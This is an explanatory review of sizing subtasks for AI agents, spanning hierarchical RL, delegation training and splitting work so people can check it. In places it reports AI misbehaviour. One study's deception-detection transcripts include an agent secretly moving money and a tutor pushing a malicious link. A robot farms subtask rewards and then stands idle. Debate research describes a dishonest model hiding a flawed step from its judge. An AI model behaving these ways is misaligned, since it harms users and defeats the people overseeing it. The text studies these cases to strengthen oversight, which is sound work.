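The agent should first determine whether a failed attempt can be undone. If it can't, as with a payment or a message to a customer, the agent should prepare the action and have a separate check approve it before carrying it out. Trying the task to find out how hard it is makes sense only for the preparation.

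If attempts are reversible, the decision depends on cost. Let p be the chance that the executor completes the undivided task, A the cost of that attempt, D the cost of dividing the task and doing the parts, and F the cost of cleaning up after a failure. If every failure comes to light and division works equally well before or after one, attempting the whole task first is cheaper when

A + (1 − p)F < pD

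For example, if attempting the whole task costs $1 and doing it in subtasks costs $4, trying the whole task first is cheaper on average when the executor succeeds more than 25 per cent of the time and failures need no cleanup. If each failure costs $10 to clean up, the threshold rises to 79 per cent. Unnoticed failures raise it further.

How much an agent should plan in advance depends on how much it can foresee. If it can name the steps and judge their difficulty, it should write the full plan and revise it when a step fails. If it can name the parts but not judge their difficulty, it should try each part whole and divide it only if the attempt fails. If each result determines what to do next, it should decide one step at a time, while keeping a broad plan that it updates every few steps or after an unexpected result.

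| Task | What the planner can foresee | Effect of a failed attempt | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the ledger | The steps, and their difficulty from the measured curve | Cheap to redo if the original entries are safe | Full plan with fixed handoffs |
| Answer a question from a database | Most of the steps | Harmless, and a failed call is visible | Full plan, revised after a failure |
| Find a mug in a strange kitchen | The parts but not their difficulty | Harmless and easy to detect | Attempt first, divide on failure |
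| Fix an unfamiliar software bug | Little until the agent has investigated | Reversible with saved versions, and tests reveal many failures | Decide step by step under a broad plan |
| Pay suppliers' invoices | The steps | Money may be lost | Full plan, with a check before each payment |

A single task can combine these policies. An agent fixing a bug might decide step by step while it looks for the cause, then write a full plan for the repair once it knows which files to change. The goal should stay fixed while the plan changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the required outcome, the evidence that will show success and the limits of the agent's authority before work begins. Otherwise, an agent that keeps failing may revise its plan until it is working on an easier task than the one it was given.

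## Training an agent to set the length of its subtasks

In every method covered so far, either a designer calculates the size of a subtask or a model chooses it by following a prompt. A designer who can train the model can instead let it try many sizes and learn from the results, as researchers do in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, policies and options

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step before it arrives. The value of a choice is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after making it.

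An option packages several actions into one choice. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, use the definition that Sutton, Precup and Singh gave in 1999, in which an option has three parts:

- a starting condition, which says in which states the agent may choose it
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

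For a robot in a building, the option "leave through the east door" could start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door and stop once the robot is through. A high-level policy chooses among such options.

Suppose the robot needs T = 100 moves to reach its goal and each option lasts c = 10 moves. The high-level policy then makes T/c = 10 decisions. With four choices at each decision, there are about a million possible sequences of options but about 10^60 sequences of single moves. Options also let the robot learn sooner which early choices were good. The simplest learning rules pass credit for reaching the goal back one decision per attempt, so the credit reaches the first decision after about 100 attempts with single moves and about 10 with options.

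Using options makes the robot less flexible because, in the standard call-and-return arrangement, the high-level policy waits until the current option ends before choosing another. If a door closes while the robot is heading for it, the robot carries on to the end of the option, which wastes about five moves on average when the door is equally likely to close at any point. The robot can instead compare the current option with the others after every move and interrupt it when another has a higher value. This makes it more responsive, but it has to deliberate at every move again.

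Options can also exclude the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a learned skill for opening doors that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that chooses every action separately could in principle learn to do this. According to *Learning with options that terminate off-policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2018), longer options generally make learning more efficient, but shorter ones can lead to a better solution if the available options don't fit the task.

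### Why learned options shrink or take over

In 2017, Bacon, Harb and Precup published the option-critic, a method that learns the options' policies and stopping rules from the task's reward. It makes an option more likely to stop in states where a fresh choice of option would have a higher value than continuing, and less likely to stop where that value would be lower.

This training rule pushes options towards a single step. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, continuing the current option is at most as good as choosing again. Training therefore shortens the current option wherever another looks even slightly better, perhaps only because of an error in the estimates. Nothing in the training lengthens options in return, because the task's reward doesn't depend on how many decisions the agent made.

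In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that in Atari video games the probability of stopping an option quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty η, called the deliberation cost, from the agent's reward each time an option ended. An option that lasts d steps on average then incurs an average penalty of η/d per step, which favours longer options.

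The charge, η, sets how much more a fresh choice must be worth than the current option before the agent switches. With η = 0.02, an agent whose current option has a value of 0.80 keeps it if a fresh choice is worth 0.81, but switches if a fresh choice is worth 0.85. In Amidar, a game where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent learned to end its options at intersections, where the player has to choose which path to take.

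These are the scores on four games when training took only the next charge into account:

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate charge did best in every game, but the pattern is less reliable than it looks, because scores varied erratically when training also added up all future charges. On Asterix, for example, the agent scored 700 with a charge of 0.010 and 8,700 with 0.025. The right charge also depends on how large the rewards are, since a charge of 0.02 hardly matters in a game that awards thousands of points.

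If the charge is too high, switching never pays and one option takes over the whole task. The same can happen when the charge falls the longer an option lasts. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several charges on Four Rooms, a small maze in which the agent has to find its way through doorways. They trained each version ten times, for 5,000 attempts, and then tested it:

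| Charge for ending an option | Average steps per option | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Falls as the option lasts longer | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Equal to the option's lead over the best alternative | 3.0 | 19.1 |

With the penalty that decreased over time, the agent switched options about once per trip but took more than twice as long to reach the goal as with no penalty. The fixed penalties made options last longer without shortening the trips. Making options last longer is therefore a poor goal in itself.

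The last row shows Ammoura and colleagues' own method. Its charge is high while the current option is clearly the best and drops to zero as soon as another is at least as good. An agent that learned the charge by maximising its reward would set it to zero, because any charge lowers the total, so they trained the charge to match the gap in value.

This helped most when the task changed. In a second environment, the agent steered a ball around obstacles, and the researchers moved the target after 250 attempts. Over the next ten attempts, their agent succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the agent with a fixed charge and 15 per cent for the agent with a charge that falls over time. Results varied widely between training runs (the standard deviations were 27 to 38 points), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

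*Let it Cook* (2026) ranks the two goals, which removes the need to choose a penalty for each decision. The agent first maximises the task's reward and then, among equally good policies, prefers the one that makes the fewest decisions. This suits tasks that involve real waiting, but the strict ranking prevents the agent from giving up a little reward to make far fewer decisions.

### How the charge differs from handoff loss

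The deliberation cost looks much like the handoff loss in the square-root formula, since a longer subtask spreads either one over more steps.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* analyses a closer parallel, in which an agent plans with an imperfect model. Small model errors compound while an option runs, so larger errors favour shorter options, while a higher penalty per decision favours longer ones. If the harm per step grows linearly with the time since the last decision, the best length again follows a square-root rule.

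But a designer measures a handoff loss and chooses a deliberation cost. The handoff loss is already in the results, because a bad note makes the agent fail and so lowers its reward. Adding a charge on top counts the same loss twice. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for a correct ledger of 100 transactions and 0 otherwise. With the success rates calculated earlier from the illustrative values, its average reward would be:

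| Charge per handoff | 5 steps per subtask | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 0.02 | −0.218 | −0.059 | −0.030 | 0.000 |

With no penalty, five steps is the best of these sizes. With a penalty of only 0.005, the best size becomes ten. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent gets the most reward by never dividing the ledger, although it then almost never gets the ledger right. A designer should therefore penalize only what the task's reward leaves out, such as token use or waiting time, and should measure it in the same units as success.

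### Experiments that varied the length

Three older experiments, none of which used a language model, varied how long an agent sticks with a high-level choice. They help separate the reasons length matters.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested agents on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, such as walking round a U-shaped corridor or pushing a block to a target. A high-level policy chose a new position for the robot every ten time steps, and a low-level policy moved its joints to get it there. Agents with this hierarchy could learn the tasks, while ordinary agents without it made almost no progress.

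The interval between goals sets both how many steps the high-level policy treats as one when it learns from recorded experience and how long the robot pursues each goal while gathering that experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. For learning, any interval above one step was enough, and longer ones were not consistently better. For gathering experience, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks and made no difference on the fourth.

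They then trained an ordinary agent, taking 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. When its updates added up rewards over three steps, the ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. The hierarchy had therefore helped mostly by finding useful experience.

Sticking with a choice for several steps helps an agent explore. A robot that takes 100 steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends up about 10 steps from where it began. If it keeps each random direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away over the same 100 steps. Nachum and colleagues got most of this benefit without a hierarchy. In one version, they trained five ordinary agents and let a randomly chosen one act for several steps at a time. This matched the hierarchical agent on every task except one.

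Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, tested a system called HIDIO with options of one, three and five steps. Two tasks used a robot arm, and the other two, GoalTask and KickBall, used a wheeled robot that had to reach a target or push a ball into a goal. With one-step options, HIDIO learned the arm tasks more slowly and failed to learn GoalTask and KickBall. Three and five steps gave similar results, except that five did better on GoalTask.

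The options had to be useful as well as long. Having a hierarchy was not enough, since HIDIO had two levels even when options lasted one step. Repeating actions was not enough either, since an ordinary agent that repeated each action three times did poorly on all four tasks.

Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*, found that the time limit for pursuing a goal can also be too long. Their agent, H2O2, learned eight tasks in a simulated world seen through a first-person camera. At each decision, it could take a single action or pursue a goal until it reached the goal or ran out of time.

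They tried limits of 7, 16 and 32 steps. The agent performed best with a limit of 7 and worst with 32, although a higher limit should have done no harm, because an option could always end early. With a limit of 32, the agent also spent less time pursuing goals. For about half of the first two billion frames of training, it set goals that its low-level policy couldn't reach. Those attempts produced poor training data, so the low-level policy didn't improve enough to reach the goals.

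A second test lowered the discount factor (γ) to encourage longer options. H2O2 discounts rewards once per decision, not once per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward 15 steps away shrinks to 0.21 of its size if the agent chooses each step separately, but to 0.35 if options cover the same distance in ten decisions. The agent used options more when γ was lower but performed worse, probably because a lower γ also reduces the weight of distant rewards.

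Even at its best, H2O2 only roughly matched a strong agent without options. The lengths that worked in these three experiments ranged from 3 to about 10 steps, but each step was a movement of a robot or a simulated body, so these lengths don't indicate how many model calls a subtask should contain.

### Rewarding subtasks without separating them

Subtasks can also guide training when no separate agent carries them out. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting leftovers in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge. The main model, GR00T-N1.5, turns camera images and a written command into movements. If the only reward is for finishing, a robot that completes every part except the last gets no more reward than one that fails immediately.

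StructRL adds a reward for each completed subtask. Claude Opus 4.8 draws up the list from the command, and a program checks the state of the simulator to see when each one is done. Completing a subtask earns

0.6 / (1 + T/T_d)

where T is the time since the last rewarded subtask and T_d is the time that the subtask took in demonstrations. A robot that keeps pace with the demonstrations earns 0.3 for a subtask, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. Each subtask pays once, and only after its prerequisites, so closing a lunch box earns nothing until the food is inside. Finishing the whole task earns 2.

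Yin and colleagues then trained a separate policy with each of eight levels of detail. For the leftovers task, the coarsest division rewarded only getting the chicken into the bowl. The division averaging five subtasks per task rewarded six events here: grasping the chicken, the vegetable and the bowl, and putting each in its place. The finest divided each of those into ten or eleven checkpoints, such as getting the gripper closer, touching the object and closing the fingers. These are the success rates, grouped by the length of the task in low-level actions:

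| Average subtasks per task | 800–1,000 actions | 1,000–1,400 actions | 1,400–2,900 actions | All 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only for finishing) | 60.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 63.0% | 59.0% | 37.6% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 62.0% | 37.3% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 57.9% | 34.1% | 46.6% |
| 14 | 61.9% | 56.2% | 29.9% | 44.1% |
| 29 | 61.7% | 54.4% | 30.1% | 43.6% |
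| 52 | 54.0% | 45.0% | 26.9% | 37.6% |

Success peaked at about five subtasks per task. With 52 subtasks, the success rate was 10.4 to 17.0 points lower, depending on task length, and lower overall than with no subtasks. The difference between 2.4 and 5 subtasks is too small to interpret, because repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by about a point and results from a new training run could vary more.

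Part of the decline comes from the total reward for completing subtasks. A robot working at the pace of the demonstrations receives a total of 1.5 for five subtasks, less than the reward of 2 for finishing the whole task. The total rises to 4.2 with 14 subtasks and 15.6 with 52, nearly eight times the reward for finishing. The robot can then get a high reward from subtasks alone, and in some runs it collected those rewards and stood idle until time ran out. When Yin and colleagues capped the total for 14 subtasks, success rose from 44.1 to 47.7 per cent.

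The timing of rewards accounts for another part. With very fine subtasks, the agent earns rewards for movements that may not help complete the task, such as reaching for a straw without picking it up. To test the effect of timing, the researchers kept the five-subtask division but moved nearly all the rewards earlier, by about three blocks of 16 actions on average. The success rate fell from 50.4 to 47.4 per cent.

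How well the task was divided also mattered. Overall success was 49.1 per cent with subtasks from Opus 4.8 and 45.7 per cent with subtasks from Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model.

But these subtasks are used only to compute the reward. One policy carries out the whole task from one command, without fresh contexts or notes. The peak at five is therefore a result about how often to reward progress on these kitchen tasks, not about how many subagents to use.

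### Language models trained to delegate

Since 2025, researchers have been training language models to divide their own work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows why prompting may not be enough. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 could start subagents when working with a long document, but did so only sporadically. Sometimes they read the entire document in one context, even when told that it exceeded the limit. At other times they passed the original question to a subagent unchanged instead of dividing the work.

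The paper therefore teaches the model specific patterns. When order doesn't matter, the agents form a tree, and each agent above the lowest level delegates half of its range of text. When order matters, as in the ledger, the agents work in sequence and carry forward a running state. If an item crosses a boundary, the agent whose range contains the start of the item is responsible for it.

When agents divide a document by halving, the size of the smallest pieces depends on when they stop. Four rounds cut a document of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 8,000, and a fifth would cut them to 4,000. A designer can use the degradation curve to decide when the agents should stop.

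*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when and how to delegate to new copies of itself, which can delegate in turn. The trained agents handled tasks too long for the model's context window and much harder than those in training, and could finish sooner than a single agent. These gains show that a model can learn to delegate, but we can't infer a best subtask size from them.

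In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the main agent creates a subagent for a subtask, waits for it to finish and folds the record of its work into a summary. The subagent shares the main agent's earlier context, so it doesn't depend on a written brief, but that context takes up part of its context window from the start. Summarising at the end of a subtask keeps the details available while the agent still needs them, whereas compaction at a token limit can happen in the middle of a calculation.

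An agent can also learn to size subtasks from good examples. *SearchSwarm* (2026) records research agents working under software that guides them to delegate. It keeps the runs in which the agents made sound decisions about when to divide a task, how much to include in each subtask and what to tell the subagent, and uses those runs as training data. A model trained this way tends to reproduce the subtask sizes common in its examples, so the choice of examples partly determines the sizes it uses.

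*SearchSwarm* also describes Agent Swarm, from the developers of Kimi, in which reinforcement learning trains only the main agent and the subagents stay fixed. That should avoid the problem in H2O2, where unreachable goals kept the low-level policy from improving. But fixing the lower level is a disadvantage if it still has much to learn. On KickBall, HIDIO did better when both levels trained together than when Zhang and colleagues trained the options first and then froze them. Fixed subagents make more sense when they are language models that can already do most of the subtasks.

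A designer who trains a model to delegate can find out how it has learned to size subtasks by logging the number of steps between each delegation and its report, on tasks of several lengths. If the typical subtask has ten steps whether the whole task has 50 or 200, the model has probably learned a fixed size. If the typical subtask grows from 25 steps to 100 over the same range, the model has learned to cut tasks in half, and its subtasks may become too large on tasks longer than those in training.

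### What carries over to language-model agents

The best-supported benefit of long options is better exploration, which helps only during training. An agent that reconciles a ledger with a finished model isn't searching for a policy, so it doesn't get this benefit from sticking with a subtask for ten steps. Credit assignment, or working out which earlier decision led to a reward, also matters only during training. Options and StructRL's partial rewards make it easier, but neither shortens the context a language model has to read.

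A classic agent also loses no information when it switches options. In the standard theory, the current state contains everything that matters for the future, and all of it is available to the next option. A language-model agent that starts each subtask from a note may lose information the note leaves out, so it may need longer subtasks than a comparable agent with options.

Both problems return when a designer trains a language model to delegate. If twenty subagents work on a ledger and the final balance is wrong, a single reward for the result doesn't show which subtask was too long or which note left out a hold. It would help to add rewards for subtask results that a program can verify, such as a correct balance at the bank's closing time. StructRL's results suggest keeping the total of these added rewards below the reward for finishing, and rewarding completed results rather than signs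 of activity. For instance, rewarding an agent for each subagent it starts would encourage it to start too many.

H2O2's failure with a limit of 32 steps suggests starting with short subtasks and raising the limit only when the executor completes most of them. No one has shown that this works for language models, but trying it takes little effort. The main agent should also be able to stop a subagent early. A subagent that reports only at the end behaves like an option that cannot be interrupted, so it keeps using tokens even if another search has already answered the question.

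## Dividing work so that people can check it

A designer can reward an agent for each subtask only if a person or program can tell a good result from a bad one. A program can check a ledger, but a person has to judge a summary of a novel or a plan for a city's buses, and the whole may be too long or complicated for anyone to judge. Dividing such a task can make it checkable, but the parts people can check aren't always the parts models do best.

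### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification as a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or grade directly. Four processes run side by side:

1. A person takes a hard question, puts a series of smaller questions to copies of the current model, and writes an answer from the replies.
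2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is to choose the smaller questions and combine the replies.
3. This imitator works with copies of the main model to answer many more hard questions.
4. The main model trains to give the same answers directly.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns these answers and can then help the person answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

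One of their test tasks works like shuffling 64 cards the same way over and over. The model has to say where a card ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. A person could divide the question by asking where the card is after 20 shuffles, then where a card in that position goes after 20 more. On five tasks like this, amplification was at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. It used 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program divided the questions in place of a person, so these tests can't show whether people can divide messy real problems.

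The finished model no longer divides the question but answers it in one go, possibly by a method quite unlike the person's. The small subtasks are used to produce training data, so they don't have to be an efficient way to work. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

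Christiano and colleagues' central assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy. If the material is too long for the person to read, the method also requires that a person can judge each part without seeing the whole. They hope that a question about a hundred-page design can be divided until each part depends only on isolated facts. In their example of comparing two public transport systems, the smallest parts include how often each system will break down and what interest the city will pay on its debt. A person can judge an estimate of the interest rate by itself, but someone higher up has to use the reports to decide whether a cheaper system is worth longer waits.

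### Summarising books from their parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. Their model, from the GPT-3 family, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries for some of these tasks and chose the better of two summaries for others, and the researchers trained the model on both.

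Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller jobs. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total checking, though. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5, so judging all 200 passages would take over 13 hours. The researchers saved time because they needed judgements on only a sample of the parts. A sample is enough for training, but much less useful for checking a particular summary. If one passage in 200 has a badly wrong summary, a person who checks 20 passages at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

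People who had read the whole book rated the finished summaries of 40 popular books from 2020. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The model's finished summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next. The people giving feedback couldn't prevent this because they judged each summary only against the text the model had just read. At the upper levels, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake looked accurate.

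Other errors came from the size of the passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand. The model reported a marriage proposal because it didn't have the rest of the chapter, which makes it clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worry that chapter summaries might leave out details that matter only later, as in a detective story, or signs of slowly growing love or resentment that each seem too minor to include.

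Yet they list not making the smallest passages shorter as one of their mistakes. Predicting which summary people would prefer had worked better in earlier research on shorter texts, and they think they might have seen progress much sooner with shorter passages. The project therefore offers reasons for both smaller and larger passages. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it divided, but a person still needs the 12 hours to read it.

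### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought (2020) restricted what people could see much more tightly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible.

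Participants who saw claims without any arguments did no better than chance at telling true ones from false ones. Judging the steps of an argument separately was more accurate, both when the argument had one level of support and when each supporting step had support of its own. So people who each see a fragment can sometimes catch a bad argument that none of them could assess as a whole. Ought presents the analysis as exploratory, and the claims were far simpler than most work that needs supervision.

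Dividing an argument into more steps also gives reviewers more chances to reject a good one. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound steps, and rejecting any step means rejecting the whole argument. A sound argument with three steps would pass 86 per cent of the time, but one with twenty steps would pass only 36 per cent of the time. Smaller steps have to be much easier to judge to make up for this.

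### Subquestions in separate contexts

When a model writes out its reasoning, a person can check the steps as well as the answer. This is useful only if the written steps led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. For example, a model may pick an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model closely related to Claude 1.3. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't include the original question. For example, to find whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the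 same number of members, the model might count the members of each band separately and then compare.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after researchers put mistakes in the reasoning | Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
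| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Writing subquestions alone made the answer depend more on the written steps, but it didn't protect the model from misleading cues. Answering them in separate contexts did, presumably because the context for counting the members of Guster doesn't include the answer the user favours. Accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but it was still slightly higher than the 79.7 per cent achieved by answering from examples with no reasoning.

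Dividing work makes the reasoning easier to check, but the middle column also points to a drawback. When an answer depends on its steps, a wrong step is more likely to make the answer wrong, as happened when Santos put false decisions into the VAT cases. Checking the steps therefore matters more when work is divided.

### Giving people the parts a model is unsure of

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that divided work between people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The experiment used 191 questions chosen because the model had little confidence in its answers. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the fifth of the subtasks where that confidence was below 0.8, and could override the model's answers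 to the rest. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

The researchers used 69 of the questions to tune their methods and reported results on the other 122. The table gives the number of correct answers, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

| Test set | Questions | People without help | Divided between model and people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
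| QuALITY (questions on long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three sets on spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Compared with people working without help, dividing the work raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains amount to two, four and two more correct answers, so they could easily be due to chance. People also contributed almost nothing to the gain on QuALITY. The model was confident about nearly every subtask and passed only 0.5 per cent of them to a person, and the result was no better than when the model worked alone.

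Dividing worked better on FACTS Search, where questions often need a chain of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. People handled almost half the subtasks, each a single look-up, and the combined result beat both people alone and the model alone. The science questions had the opposite result because answering them required considering several expert constraints together. On some of them, the model was at least 90 per cent confident in every part, requested no help and reached the wrong answer.

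#### How the original question disappeared

The deception sets contain transcripts in which an AI assistant or agent may be working against its user, and the question is whether the AI's behaviour is suspicious. After the work was divided, every answer was wrong.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one conversation, a tutor supposedly giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the fourteen subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and verifying payments. Neither list included checking whether the assistant was secretly doing something wrong. The model was also confident about its gardening answers, so it had no reason to pass them to a person.

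About a third of the transcripts in the full sets were innocent, so even a program that always answered "not suspicious" would normally get a few right. A score of zero out of 17 suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question. The main problem was how the planner wrote the subtasks. Halving or doubling their size would not have helped if they were still about gardening.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure to address this failure. A Google Gemini model stated the overall objective, explained how each subtask contributed to it, and let the person review the final answer. People's accuracy on 3,957 questions related to AI safety rose from 62.5 per cent without help to 64.5 per cent with it.

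Despite that small improvement, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, while it rose by 11.5 percentage points on those Gemini got right. The share of all questions on which a person could have corrected Gemini therefore fell from 13.2 to about 8 per cent. When people judged whether an agent's plan was unsafe, they caught 84.9 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans with this help and 89.7 per cent without it.

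A likely reason is that the model had already filled in most of the work, so people were reading its confident answers instead of working out their own. On one set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgement before showing the model's, though they haven't tested this. They caution that their comparisons between working with and without help are observational, so other differences may explain part of the change.

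### Flaws that no single part reveals

In all these experiments, someone who looks at the faulty part has a chance of noticing the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where this fails, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while studying debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges one disputed step. The honest model is supposed to win by pointing out the flaw in the other model's argument.

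Suppose a dishonest model supports a false claim with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, and neither it nor the honest model opposing it can identify that step. Each step then looks 99 per cent likely to be right. The honest model can only point out that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a judge who examines one step at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because many true claims need them. Cutting the argument into smaller steps makes each one easier to read but doesn't make the mistake easier to find.

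In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in reply. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the doubts about the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a 37 per cent chance of being right, as in the 100-step ledger calculation. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't show that any of these estimates is wrong.

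The proof that the honest side can win requires a stable argument, which means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. An honest prover would need an argument with fewer essential steps, or with several independent lines of support. It isn't known whether most true claims of practical interest have such an argument. The result is also a theorem, so it doesn't show how well people would do as judges.

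### Parts that still need judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that dividing a hard-to-judge question often produces smaller questions of the same sort. The paper considers a plan to have AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next AI system is safe to use. Much of that research consists of questions without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. For example, deciding whether a new system has hidden aims includes deciding how much an experiment on a different, specially built model tells us about the new system. Experts may disagree about that just as they disagree about the whole question.

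Bowkis and colleagues still think dividing is useful, provided each part is easier to judge correctly than the main question. This condition is much weaker than the one amplification seemed to need. The parts don't have to be easy, and reviewers don't have to agree on all of them. But nobody knows how often even this condition holds for research of this kind.

They are more worried about combining the judgements. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, they could all be wrong about one time in ten. A reviewer who checks one paper at a time may find no fault in any of them. Voting among agents has the same problem when the agents share mistakes. Bowkis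 and colleagues think that no existing method, including prover-estimator debate, deals satisfactorily with such connections.

One argument for dividing work into fewer, larger parts is that when a conclusion rests on fewer pieces of evidence, a reviewer can more easily see what they have in common. But somebody has to choose those pieces, and if an agent does, the reviewer has to trust its choice.

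### Choosing parts that people can check

A part should be small enough for a person to judge and large enough for the person to see what it is for. That can be smaller or larger than the size at which the agent is most likely to succeed:

| Task | What suits the agent | What suits the person checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the ledger | About five transactions, for the small model in the experiment | One day's transactions, with the bank's closing balance |
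| Answer a question that needs several look-ups | The whole question, if the model handles the context well | One look-up, with its source |
| Summarise a novel | The whole book, if the model can read it reliably | A passage and its summary, with enough of the chapter to understand it |
| Decide whether an assistant is deceiving its user | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, with suspicious passages marked |

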